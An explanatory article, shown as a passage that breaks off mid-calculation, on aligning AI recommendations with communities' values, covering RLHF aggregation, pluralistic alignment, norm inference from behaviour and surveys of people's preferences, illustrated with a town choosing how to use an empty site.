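# Aligning AI Recommendations with the Aspirations of Diverse Communities

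## What it means to align AI recommendations with a community's aspirations

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend, want and consider acceptable. Much of the theory starts with whether a system does what one person meant by a request, but many systems now serve many people at once. A ranking system orders the posts that a whole neighbourhood sees. A town council can ask a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to write text, to compare plans for a piece of land. Both systems produce recommendations that affect people who want different things, some of which have never shown in their behaviour.

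Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical part, how to get values into a machine reliably, and a normative part, which values to put there. Gabriel doubts that engineers can finish the technical part first and add the values afterwards. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, teaches a program to maximise a numerical reward. Maximising a total suits some moral outlooks, especially utilitarianism, much better than the view that each person has rights which no total can override. A town that hands its decision to such a program has therefore taken a position, probably without discussing it, on how to weigh one resident's loss against another's gain. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, replaces the question of whether a system is aligned with three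 that fit a community better: is it aligned enough, for whom, and what is lost in aligning it?

### Preferences, values, norms and aspirations

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another at a given moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls it a thin concept because the ranking doesn't show why the person made it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that when someone puts career before relationships, her choices look the same whether she is driven by her own ambition or by pressure from others.

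A *value* is a standard a person uses across many choices to judge what is worth choosing. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that the standard must matter to the person as more than a means to something else. Preferences depend on both a person's values and their current understanding of the options, so a new fact can reverse a preference without changing the value behind it.

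A *norm* is a shared expectation in a group about what its members should or should not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives examples as small as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Other people's disapproval keeps norms in place, even unfair ones. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' piece on *Norms in the Wild*, holds that people's preference for following a norm is conditional on what they think others do and expect. On that account, a norm can collapse once people stop expecting each other to comply, even if nobody's tastes have changed.

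An *aspiration* is what a person or group hopes to become or bring about, and endorses on reflection, whether or not present behaviour shows it. In *Aspiration*, reviewed by Thomason (2019), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that a person aspires by working towards a value she does not yet fully grasp, as someone might go to yoga classes in the hope of coming to appreciate yoga. Callard separates trying from pretending. Thomason agrees that they differ but doubts that the person herself can always tell which she is doing, especially early on or when everyone around her approves of the ambition. This is a problem for anyone who plans simply to ask people about their aspirations, because someone with a half-formed aspiration cannot describe it completely, and what she does describe may be what she thinks she ought to want.

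Preferences, values, norms and aspirations can conflict in a single evening of scrolling. At eleven at night, a 22-year-old opens her town's news feed and taps a video of a fight outside a school, skipping a report on the council's budget. Her tap shows what she prefers at that moment. But she values accuracy, and would readily say that the video's source is worthless. She partly wants to share the video but doesn't, because her neighbours' group has a norm against spreading unproven accusations. She also hopes to stand for the council one day, which would take the kind of knowledge the budget report contains. A system that learns only from taps would detect only her momentary preference, which is the one of the four she would least like it to act on.

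Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) examined this sort of gap in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Their 20 participants, young American adults, said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a service that rates news outlets, scores as unreliable. The researchers then asked them to build a feed for an imaginary user. These feeds were higher in quality than a reference feed that maximised engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. In choosing items, they weighed accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance to that user. The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately left out the four people who had none. Choosing well for an imaginary person is also probably easier than choosing well for oneself.

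Behaviour can also mislead in worse ways. Gabriel lists choices that harm the chooser, as in addiction; preferences about how other people should live; and preferences that people have lowered to fit poor circumstances. The last of these seems the most serious for a whole community. People in a district that has had no library for thirty years may have stopped asking for one, and the data would look the same if they were content without it.

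A *community* is a group with shared circumstances, practices or membership, whose members may still disagree. "The community wants a park" is therefore always shorthand for the result of some procedure, and different procedures can produce different results from the same people. Who belongs to the community and whether some of its wishes should carry no weight are separate disputes.

### How a language model learns from human comparisons

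Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to shape a language model's behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that RLHF exists because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes one good. Developers have a model that can already follow instructions write two answers to the same prompt, and a person, the annotator, picks the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices so that it can score any answer by predicting how much people would approve of it. Then they adjust the first model to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

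The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two answers, the chance that an annotator picks y over z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a gap of about 1.39 gives the higher-scoring option an 80% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

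Now suppose that annotators picked y over z 80% of the time. Every annotator might lean towards y and sometimes slip, or four-fifths might always want y and one-fifth always want z. The fitted gap is 1.39 either way, because the reward model receives the choices without information about who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high-school students on getting into college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

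With three or more answers, pooling annotators' preferences implicitly applies a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to a rival, averaged over its rivals. Suppose that 55% of annotators rank a blunt answer first, a cautious one second and an evasive one last, while the other 45% rank them cautious, evasive, blunt. The blunt answer beats each rival by 55% to 45%, so it averages 55%. The cautious answer gets 45% against the blunt one and 100% against the evasive one, so it averages 72.5%. The reward model therefore ranks the cautious answer first, although a majority of annotators prefer the blunt one.

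In this sense, a single reward model tends towards an average person. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint about Borda count, that it can rank bland answers that nobody much minds above distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This hardly matters when annotators broadly agree, and averaging then reduces the effect of individual mistakes. But when annotators disagree, a model that maximises average preference "may be well-aligned to no one in particular", as Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They cite research in which ChatGPT showed a mixture of cultural attitudes that matched no real population.

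The last step of training can tilt the model much further towards the majority's answer. In the idealised case, it multiplies the model's odds of giving y rather than z by e^(β × gap), where β sets how hard the developers push for reward. Suppose annotators split 80–20 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. At β = 1, the odds become 4 to 1, which matches the annotators' split. At β = 3, they become 64 to 1, and the model gives the answer preferred by one-fifth of the annotators less than 2% of the time. Many developers lose the split even earlier by recording only the majority's verdict on each pair. In the tests in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models separated two answers about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, so the scores didn't reveal the disagreement. Training a model on written principles instead shifts the difficulty to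 the principles, Halpern and colleagues note, because somebody still has to choose them and decide what happens when they conflict.

### A town with an empty site, and three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values differ, without averaging the differences away. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three versions of it, which a small example helps to distinguish. A town of 100 residents must choose one use for an empty site. The residents fall into three groups.

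| Group | Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45 | Housing | Workshops | Park |
| B | 35 | Park | Workshops | Housing |
| C | 20 | Workshops | Park | Housing |

*Overton pluralism* means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. For a question x, these answers form a set W(x), and an Overton-pluralistic model's response covers all of W(x). If a resident asks what the town should build, the model makes the case for housing, for workshops and for a park. The weak point is that somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and too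 broad a definition produces false balance by giving a fringe view the same space as a common one. Stating how much support each answer has would help, though Sorensen and colleagues noted that the models of the time did this poorly.

*Steerable pluralism* means answering from a perspective that someone requests. The model receives a question *x* and an attribute *a*, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and its answer must faithfully reflect *a*. A steerable model could give a housing supporter the best argument that a Group B resident would make. Such answers risk stereotyping the group. The 35 people in Group B share a ranking, but one may want somewhere to walk a dog and another may dread the traffic that new flats would bring.

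A model shows *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as a given population would. If 45% of a community would choose housing, 35% a park and 20% workshops, the model gives those answers in the same proportions when asked many times. Researchers want this from a model that stands in for survey respondents. However, the model will also express a harmful opinion often if that opinion is common, and someone must first decide which population to match.

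All three are ways of answering, but the town has only one site and must choose what to build on it. An Overton answer would inform the council but leave it with the same choice to make. With a distributional answer, the council would build whichever option the model happened to give when the clerk asked.

Sorensen and colleagues also checked whether alignment training had narrowed the spread of answers. They compared models' answers before and after that training with survey data, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two spreads of answers are identical. For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and from American respondents from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance rose in every other comparison except GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. These models are now several generations old, but the results are what one would expect if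 training exaggerates majorities.

Newer evidence is more limited. Bao and colleagues gave four current models 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting aims, legitimate disagreement or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly. The set is small and mixes three problems, so it is at best weak evidence that models still underrepresent disagreement. Methods have advanced. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) produced Overton-style answers by having a general model work with several community-specific models and another that summarises. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to produce such answers alone. For steerable pluralism, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models that developers fit to particular users or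 groups.

### From observation to correction

Turning the aspirations of 100 residents into a recommendation takes seven stages: observe, ask, interpret, model, combine, recommend and correct. Any one stage can fail even if the others succeed.

The council can begin by observing who uses the existing park, how long the housing waiting list is, and which posts about the site the neighbours endorse. Some wishes don't show in behaviour, so it then has to ask residents what they want. Their answers still need interpreting. Group A may put housing first because its members hope their grown children can stay in the town, or because last month's rent rises frightened them. The table looks the same in both cases, but a fall in rents would remove only the fear.

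The next requirement is a model of the community that can predict how residents would judge a proposal nobody has put to them, such as workshops with flats above. Combining residents' rankings of the options into one result requires a procedure called an aggregation rule. Arrow's theorem shows that no such rule can meet all of a short list of fairness conditions when there are three or more options.

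Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that summing preferences is the wrong goal in any case. They would have an AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people with a stake in it. Residents who will never agree about the park might well agree that an adviser must state the costs honestly and say who loses under each plan. Such standards would make the advice more trustworthy, but the council would still have to choose a plan. They therefore seem better suited to governing the adviser than to replacing the vote.

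The recommendation itself may take the form of a ranked feed, a chatbot's answer or a paper for the council. Correction has to follow because people change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people with personal assistants, where each assistant keeps a running estimate M of its user's values V:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

λ sets how fast the estimate updates. At λ = 0.1, nearly half of the estimate still rests on values from more than seven updates back. The simulated assistant also pulls its user towards M, so a strong pull can hold someone to old values after their circumstances change. Because the user and the assistant still agree, the user continues to trust it. The simulation shows how such lock-in could arise and isn't evidence that it has happened to anyone, but it gives reason to doubt that a system's agreement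 with its users proves it serves them well. LaCroix proposes an institutional remedy, a standing way for the people a system affects to contest and reshape its decisions. In the town, this could simply mean setting a date to reopen the question before building starts and naming an official who has to answer objections.

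## Inferring norms and values from how a community behaves

Behaviour is the easiest evidence for a council to collect, because it doesn't require a survey and residents have already left years of it in footpaths, forum threads and votes on each other's posts. A system that learns from this evidence has to infer why people acted as they did, and most actions have several possible reasons. For example, someone who keeps off a lawn may be following a norm or may just like the path.

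Psychologists distinguish a *descriptive norm*, what others actually do, from an *injunctive norm*, what people think others would approve or disapprove of. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) credits this distinction to Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren. An observer can find a descriptive norm by counting what people do, but has to infer shared expectations, which are injunctive norms.

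### A norm or a preference?

Bayesian norm inference treats "a norm forbids this" and "people simply prefer otherwise" as rival explanations, and asks how well each one predicts what people do. The observer starts with a degree of belief in the norm and updates it after every action:

odds after = odds before × P(action | norm) / P(action | no norm)

Suppose an observer in the town's park assigns a probability of 0.1 to there being a norm against crossing the grass. If the norm exists, people take the detour around the grass with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, they take it with probability 0.2, because some people like the path. Each detour the observer sees multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the probability rises to 0.33 after one detour, 0.69 after two and 0.91 after three.

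The multiplication is valid only if three different people made the detours. One woman who walks her dog around the edge every morning may have a favourite route, but strangers are unlikely to share her preference by chance. An observer can separate norms from desires because a norm applies to everyone in the setting, while desires vary from person to person.

Violations are also evidence. If a fourth person walks straight across, the odds that the norm exists fall by a factor of eight (0.1/0.8), and the belief drops to 0.56. If a passer-by then tells him off, and a telling-off is ten times more likely where the norm exists, the belief rises to 0.93, higher than before he crossed.

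People seem to reason in roughly this way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 American participants two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table and another diner may object; in the other, someone drops paper in the street in front of a witness. Participants' belief in a norm fell when the first character broke it and rose again when the onlooker objected. In the littering story, a model that included both norms and desires had a correlation of 0.93 with participants' judgments, compared with 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. In the tray story, the desires-only model did as well as the full one, so the result is less clear. Many participants were also sure that both norms existed before anything happened, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how people learn unfamiliar norms.

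Now suppose it rained overnight and the grass is mud. People would avoid it 90% of the time with or without a norm, so a detour is no evidence either way and the belief should stay at 0.1. An observer that doesn't know about the mud will still multiply the odds of a norm by 4.5 after each detour, and its belief will reach 0.91 after three. An observer that allows a 30% chance of mud will reach only 0.27, with most of the remaining probability on mud. A hundred more detours would leave it there, because detours are equally likely with either mud or a norm. To tell them apart, the observer would have to see what people do when the ground dries, or whether anyone objects when somebody crosses.

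The same problem affects more elaborate methods. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a program that observes people travelling, infers their destinations and lists the other routes they could have taken. It treats anything they could have passed through but consistently avoided as possibly forbidden. The program can learn without observing any punishment, which is useful where nearly everyone complies. But Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that it ignores how much time, effort or money different actions take, so it can mistake a slow or expensive route for a forbidden one. It can also mark a harmless place as forbidden if every road to it is forbidden.

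### Learning many norms at once

A real community has many norms, and a newcomer doesn't know in advance which to look for. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested whether a program could identify a community's norms from a list of 68 possible ones. They simulated an orchard beside a river, where apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and another forbade taking apples from someone else's territory. A newcomer watched the agents for 300 steps.

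The newcomer assumes that everyone else already knows the norms and follows them while pursuing their own rewards. This is often false, since the others may be guessing too, but it saves the newcomer from having to work out what each agent believes about the rules. It updates its belief in each candidate norm ν separately:

P(ν) after ∝ P(others' actions | ν) × P(ν) before

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To find the middle term, the newcomer works out how each agent would plan if ν were in force. It then assigns each action a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the future reward the agent could expect from that action, minus any penalty for breaking ν. Passing up ripe apples on a neighbour's land is strong evidence of a norm, because an agent that cared only about apples would have taken them.

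The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, where the newcomer's average belief reached only 0.4. Farmers had to chase their cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist.

The newcomer also learned far too many norms. By the end, it was at least 95% confident in 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had learned were real. When there was just one real norm to find, only 6% were. Some of the false norms were near-duplicates, since a duty to clean the river at 30% dirt implies a duty to clean it at 40%. Others repeated the mud problem. The newcomer sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because it never saw anyone move under those conditions,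 but the cleaners had never let the river get that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". An adviser that made the same mistake in a town would present the residents' habits to the council as rules.

Further simulations replaced ageing agents with newcomers who didn't know the norms. Prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but duties faded even with lifespans of 600. Everyone visibly follows a prohibition nearly all the time, while a duty shows only when something triggers it and only in the people it applies to. So an observer will probably be better at learning what a community forbids than what its members owe each other.

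Another simulation had no experienced agents. Three learners watched each other, tried out rules they thought might exist, and eventually agreed on a shared set without any punishment. Many of the rules served no purpose. Each agent's guesses had become evidence for the others, and something similar could plausibly happen in a forum where AI systems write many of the posts.

### Language models as newcomers

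Oldenburg and Tan's program chooses from a fixed list of rules. A language model can consider any rule that can be put into words, but current models make poor use of the evidence. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated cafés, shops and post offices, each with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape the queue should take. Agents can break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone appears when they do. After 200 steps of learning, the model had to run errands without a single violation. Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of trials when it was told the norm, so most of the difficulty lay in working out the norm. Humans reached 88%, but that figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it is a poor guide to how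 a typical person would do.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesised that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that would have broken such a rule, all without penalty, but the model revised its hypothesis only after its own move was penalised. A Bayesian observer would have dropped the hypothesis after a handful of those moves. An adviser that learns this way has to offend people before it finds out what offends them. Further training helped only slightly. One small model went from 0% to 13.7% on norms it hadn't seen, but still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

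Models may also copy habits that aren't norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) sent a newcomer into a group of AI agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". Some members also had quirks that nobody enforced. The researchers tested helper models that edited the newcomer's messages to help it fit in. The helpers copied the quirks along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks.

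Wynn and colleagues then limited replies to 200 words and introduced long quirks, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them left less room for the rest of the reply. Gemma 4 31B, the best helper, kept the quirks, and both its norm-following and the newcomer's accuracy fell by more than half. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when they lose something by copying. Stronger models may do better than these helpers. Li and colleagues gave every background agent the same meaningless habit, and GPT-5.6 Sol never treated it as the norm, though they tested this only on eight norms that the model had already mastered.

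### Turning acceptance into training data

Online communities seldom mark offenders with a red cross. They do leave *acceptance signals*, traces of group approval in ordinary behaviour, such as upvotes, replies or content left standing. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, use these signals to train a language model without asking anyone to compare answers. They reason that the replies a community accepts in similar situations tend to resemble one another, so a new reply that resembles many of them probably fits in. The method has five steps:

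1. **Embed the accepted replies.** An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, gives each post and each accepted reply a position in space. Texts with similar meanings end up close together.
2. **Find similar contexts.** For a new post h, the method finds the most similar past posts, 150 of them in the main tests. Call this set B(h).
3. **Estimate local density.** The method scores a candidate reply by how closely the accepted replies to those 150 posts crowd around it.
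4. **Form preference pairs.** Of two candidate replies, the one in the denser region becomes the "preferred" one.
5. **Train.** Direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to RLHF, adjusts the language model to favour the preferred reply in each pair. It needs no separate reward model.

The density in step 3 comes from a kernel, a function that gives nearby points more weight than distant ones. For a candidate reply at position x, in community c, the score is

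log p(x | h, c) = log [ (1/|B(h)|) × Σ K(x, x_j) ] + constant

K(x, x_j) = e^(−‖x − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the accepted replies x_j to the posts in B(h), ‖x − x_j‖ is the distance between two replies, and σ sets how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. Gerard and Volkova set σ from the median distance between points. With σ = 1 and only three accepted replies, at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from a candidate, the kernel values are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14, which average 0.54. A rival candidate at distances 2, 2.5 and 3 averages 0.06, so the first becomes the preferred reply.

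The search for similar contexts matters because the same reply can be fine in one thread and cruel in another. "You should have checked the paperwork" might pass under a question about parking permits, but not under one about a funeral. Gerard and Volkova tested this on pairs of Reddit replies where members' votes showed which one the community preferred. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method identified the preferred reply; guessing would score 0.50. The supervised model is a reward model trained on labelled preferences.

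| Community | Density across the whole community | Density in similar contexts | Supervised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/askhr | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/askbaking | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| r/askhistorians | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

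Local density beats whole-community density in every community tested, and in r/askhistorians it comes within two points of the supervised model. It does much worse in r/askculinary, where it improves on guessing by seven points, compared with 22 for the supervised model. It also tends to be less accurate when a community's vote was close.

These scores don't quite test the theory, because for this experiment Gerard and Volkova put every training reply into the reference pool, including the ones that had lost the vote. The density therefore measured what was typical, whether or not members had approved of it. Typical replies tend to win votes, but this is only indirect evidence that acceptance signals a community's norms and values.

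They then applied the method to communities where asking people to label examples could do harm. These were eating-disorder support communities on three platforms and Russian-language groups on the social network VK that document a conflict. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and compared it with an unadapted model, a model given examples of community posts in its prompt, and a model trained to imitate the community's text directly. The figures show how often judges preferred the density-trained model.

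| Community | Against the unadapted model | Against examples in the prompt | Against imitation training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict documentation, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The comparison with imitation training in the last column matters most for the theory, because that training uses the same community text without the density step. The method's advantage there is real but small, between four and eight points above an even split. Three language models served as judges, and they agreed with the majority of human experts in 78% of the cases the researchers checked. Random mistakes by the judges would hide part of the method's advantage, but a shared bias toward a certain style could also make the method look better than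 it is.

The judges also considered only whether a reply was relevant and whether it sounded authentic. They did not assess whether it would help the person receiving it, which is a serious gap for a support group.

The method can fail badly when none of the candidate replies resembles anything the community has accepted. In a thread about whether it was safe to buy a weight-loss drug from pharmacies that mix their own, both candidates were poor, and the method ranked a general remark about the keto diet above a question about the drug's supply. The formula always produces a ranking, even when the differences are noise, and training then treats that ranking as a preference.

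### Predicting what a community will upvote

Instead of training a model, a council might try describing its community to a general-purpose one. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 75,000 Reddit comments from 15 communities, including r/AskHistorians, r/legaladvice and r/socialism. They counted a comment as valued if its score was in the top 5% for its community, and as not valued if its score was below the 70th percentile. They left out the comments in between, which made the task easier.

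The measure is the chance that a model ranks a random valued comment above a random one from the other group, so guessing would score 0.5. Goyal and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini in several ways. GPT-4o scored best, at 0.62, when given a description of the community and the parent comment (the one being replied to). Asking these models to reason step by step didn't help consistently. Encoders trained separately on each community's comments averaged 0.74. Two small language models reached about 0.70 after light training when they could also see the parent comment.

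With plain prompts, the language models erred mostly in one direction, rejecting more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. They tended to mark down short, joking or profane comments as low effort, and they missed in-jokes in gaming communities. In r/AskHistorians they made the opposite mistake and overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Ranking comments by their lack of toxic language scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so politeness is a poor stand-in for what a community values.

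This is fairly weak evidence about what language models can do today. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and the prompted models are well behind current ones. Their prompts also included at most three examples, while an encoder could train on up to 4,000 comments from a single community. The comparison mostly shows that data from the community itself are valuable.

Goyal and colleagues stress that each community needs its own model, but the same encoder trained on all 15 communities together scored 0.73, only 0.01 lower. Most of what it learned must have been common to these Reddit communities.

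### Why acceptance is not endorsement

Even a perfect predictor of upvotes would predict only momentary choices, which can differ a good deal from what a community's members want on reflection. Gerard and Volkova treat acceptance as a description of how norms work in practice and warn against reading it as consent.

A community's most active members are overrepresented in the record of its behaviour. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2016), in *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, found that a small percentage of active users produced half of the content in their Facebook and Twitter data. The most active users were largely the same people over time and were closely connected, so their posts were not independent opinions. If five of the town's 100 residents write half the posts in the neighbours' forum, the densest region will form around those five. Counting each resident once would help,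 but it would still leave out those who never post.

People overestimate how many social media users post harmful content. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) documented this in three studies with 1,090 participants (*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*). Hedrih (2026) reports that participants thought 43% of Reddit users posted severely toxic comments and 47% of Facebook users shared false news, while the real shares were between 3% and 8.5% (*Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute*). A program that counts posts without counting the people behind them could produce a similarly distorted picture of the community.

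Platforms also shape the behaviour that a system then learns from. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik et al. ran a randomised experiment that manipulated the ratings users saw on a social news site. An existing positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct artificial negative ratings but added to artificial positive ones, so the errors didn't cancel out. A comment's score therefore partly reflects who happened to vote first, and a feed that ranks popular posts higher would strengthen the effect. Coordinated groups can exploit this by upvoting their own posts until a model learns to treat their views as the local norm.

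Silence is ambiguous. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper describe a "digital desert" of content that nobody ever sees, so a post there gets no upvotes however good it is. A resident who never votes may be content, busy or wary of the neighbours. Someone who left the forum because of how members treated her leaves no further signal, although her departure may be the most informative event there. All of these cases appear as the same empty space in the density calculation.

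Methods that infer norms from behavior learn harmful norms as readily as good ones. Suppose that tenants never speak at a town's residents' meetings because the homeowners talk over them. An observer who attends a few meetings will correctly infer a norm against tenants speaking. A system that then drafts agendas or ranks comments to fit that norm will help enforce it.

Observing more behaviour cannot correct this, because the norm produces the behaviour. Gerard and Volkova suggest filtering the training data or adding safety constraints afterwards, but both require someone to judge which norms are harmful. They also say that explicit human supervision remains necessary where a community is small, polarised or changing quickly. By that standard, a town of 100 residents in dispute over an empty site would need supervision, since it is small and divided.

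## Asking people what they want through comparisons, surveys and group interviews

A council can't learn from footpaths and forum threads why Group B wants a park or what residents who never post would say. To find out, it has to ask residents. It could have them compare plans written by a language model, rate statements, answer questions in their own words, or talk in small groups with a facilitator.

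Comparisons, which provide the data for RLHF, are quick. OpenAI has used a comparison survey to check its Model Spec, the written rules for its models, against public opinion. But as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a choice doesn't show a person's reasons, how strongly they feel, or whether they were thinking of themselves or of the public good. People also can't use a comparison to raise something that neither option mentions.

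Ratings record strength of feeling and are easy to compare across people, but they work less well for rules. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya et al., 2024) argues that people rating a rule mix what they want with their guesses about what it would do. A resident who wants honest advice might reject "always present both sides" because she expects it to obscure the facts. The paper proposes taking objectives from the public and having experts help write rules that serve those objectives.

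Open-ended answers let people raise anything, but someone has to interpret them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), not to be confused with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' similarly titled paper, describes a way to turn such text into principles for a model. The method derives some principles from the reasons people write for their comparisons, and keeps those that best predict people's choices. It derives others from people's general statements about values, and keeps those closest in meaning to the rest, as a rough substitute for consensus. This second test would probably discard a value that only a few people hold.

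Facilitated groups give people time to explain themselves and to hear objections. The groups are too small to show how common a view is, and a confident speaker can sway the others.

### The answers people never see

Comparisons are also limited by the answers people are given to choose from. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, religious annotators can only pick the one they dislike least, and the data won't show that they wanted a religious reply.

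For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling firm YouGov matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them.

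Most prompts used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from *traditional* values, which stress religion, family and authority, to *secular-rational* values, which stress reason and accept social change. The other runs from *survival* values, which put economic and physical security first, to *self-expression* values, which put individual autonomy first. Zhang and colleagues scored a traditional or survival answer as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

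People in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and in English nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of people had values in the models' corner, scoring at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. This figure doesn't measure how many of the models' answers people would accept.

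Two choices in the analysis make the exact figure less certain. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the balanced one and had to choose which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. An answer that leaned only slightly that way would score a full 1, which could exaggerate how far the models lean. GPT-4o also made mistakes, matching the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

The analysis also left out every case where a person chose the default Llama answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these choices, because the default usually leaned towards self-expression and including it gave people two chances to pick that side. But the default's popularity suggests that many people are fairly content with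 ordinary model answers, perhaps for reasons unrelated to values. Including it shifted people's scores towards self-expression, though a significant share in every country still preferred survival-oriented answers. The models do seem to neglect many people, but the 41% figure is too precise as an estimate of how many they serve.

Results looked similar across the five countries, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same country. A chatbot tuned to the average Italian's preferences would therefore suit many Italians poorly.

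### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words, a setting called temperature. Each run is independent of the rest. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, the chance that four runs include at least one is

1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15

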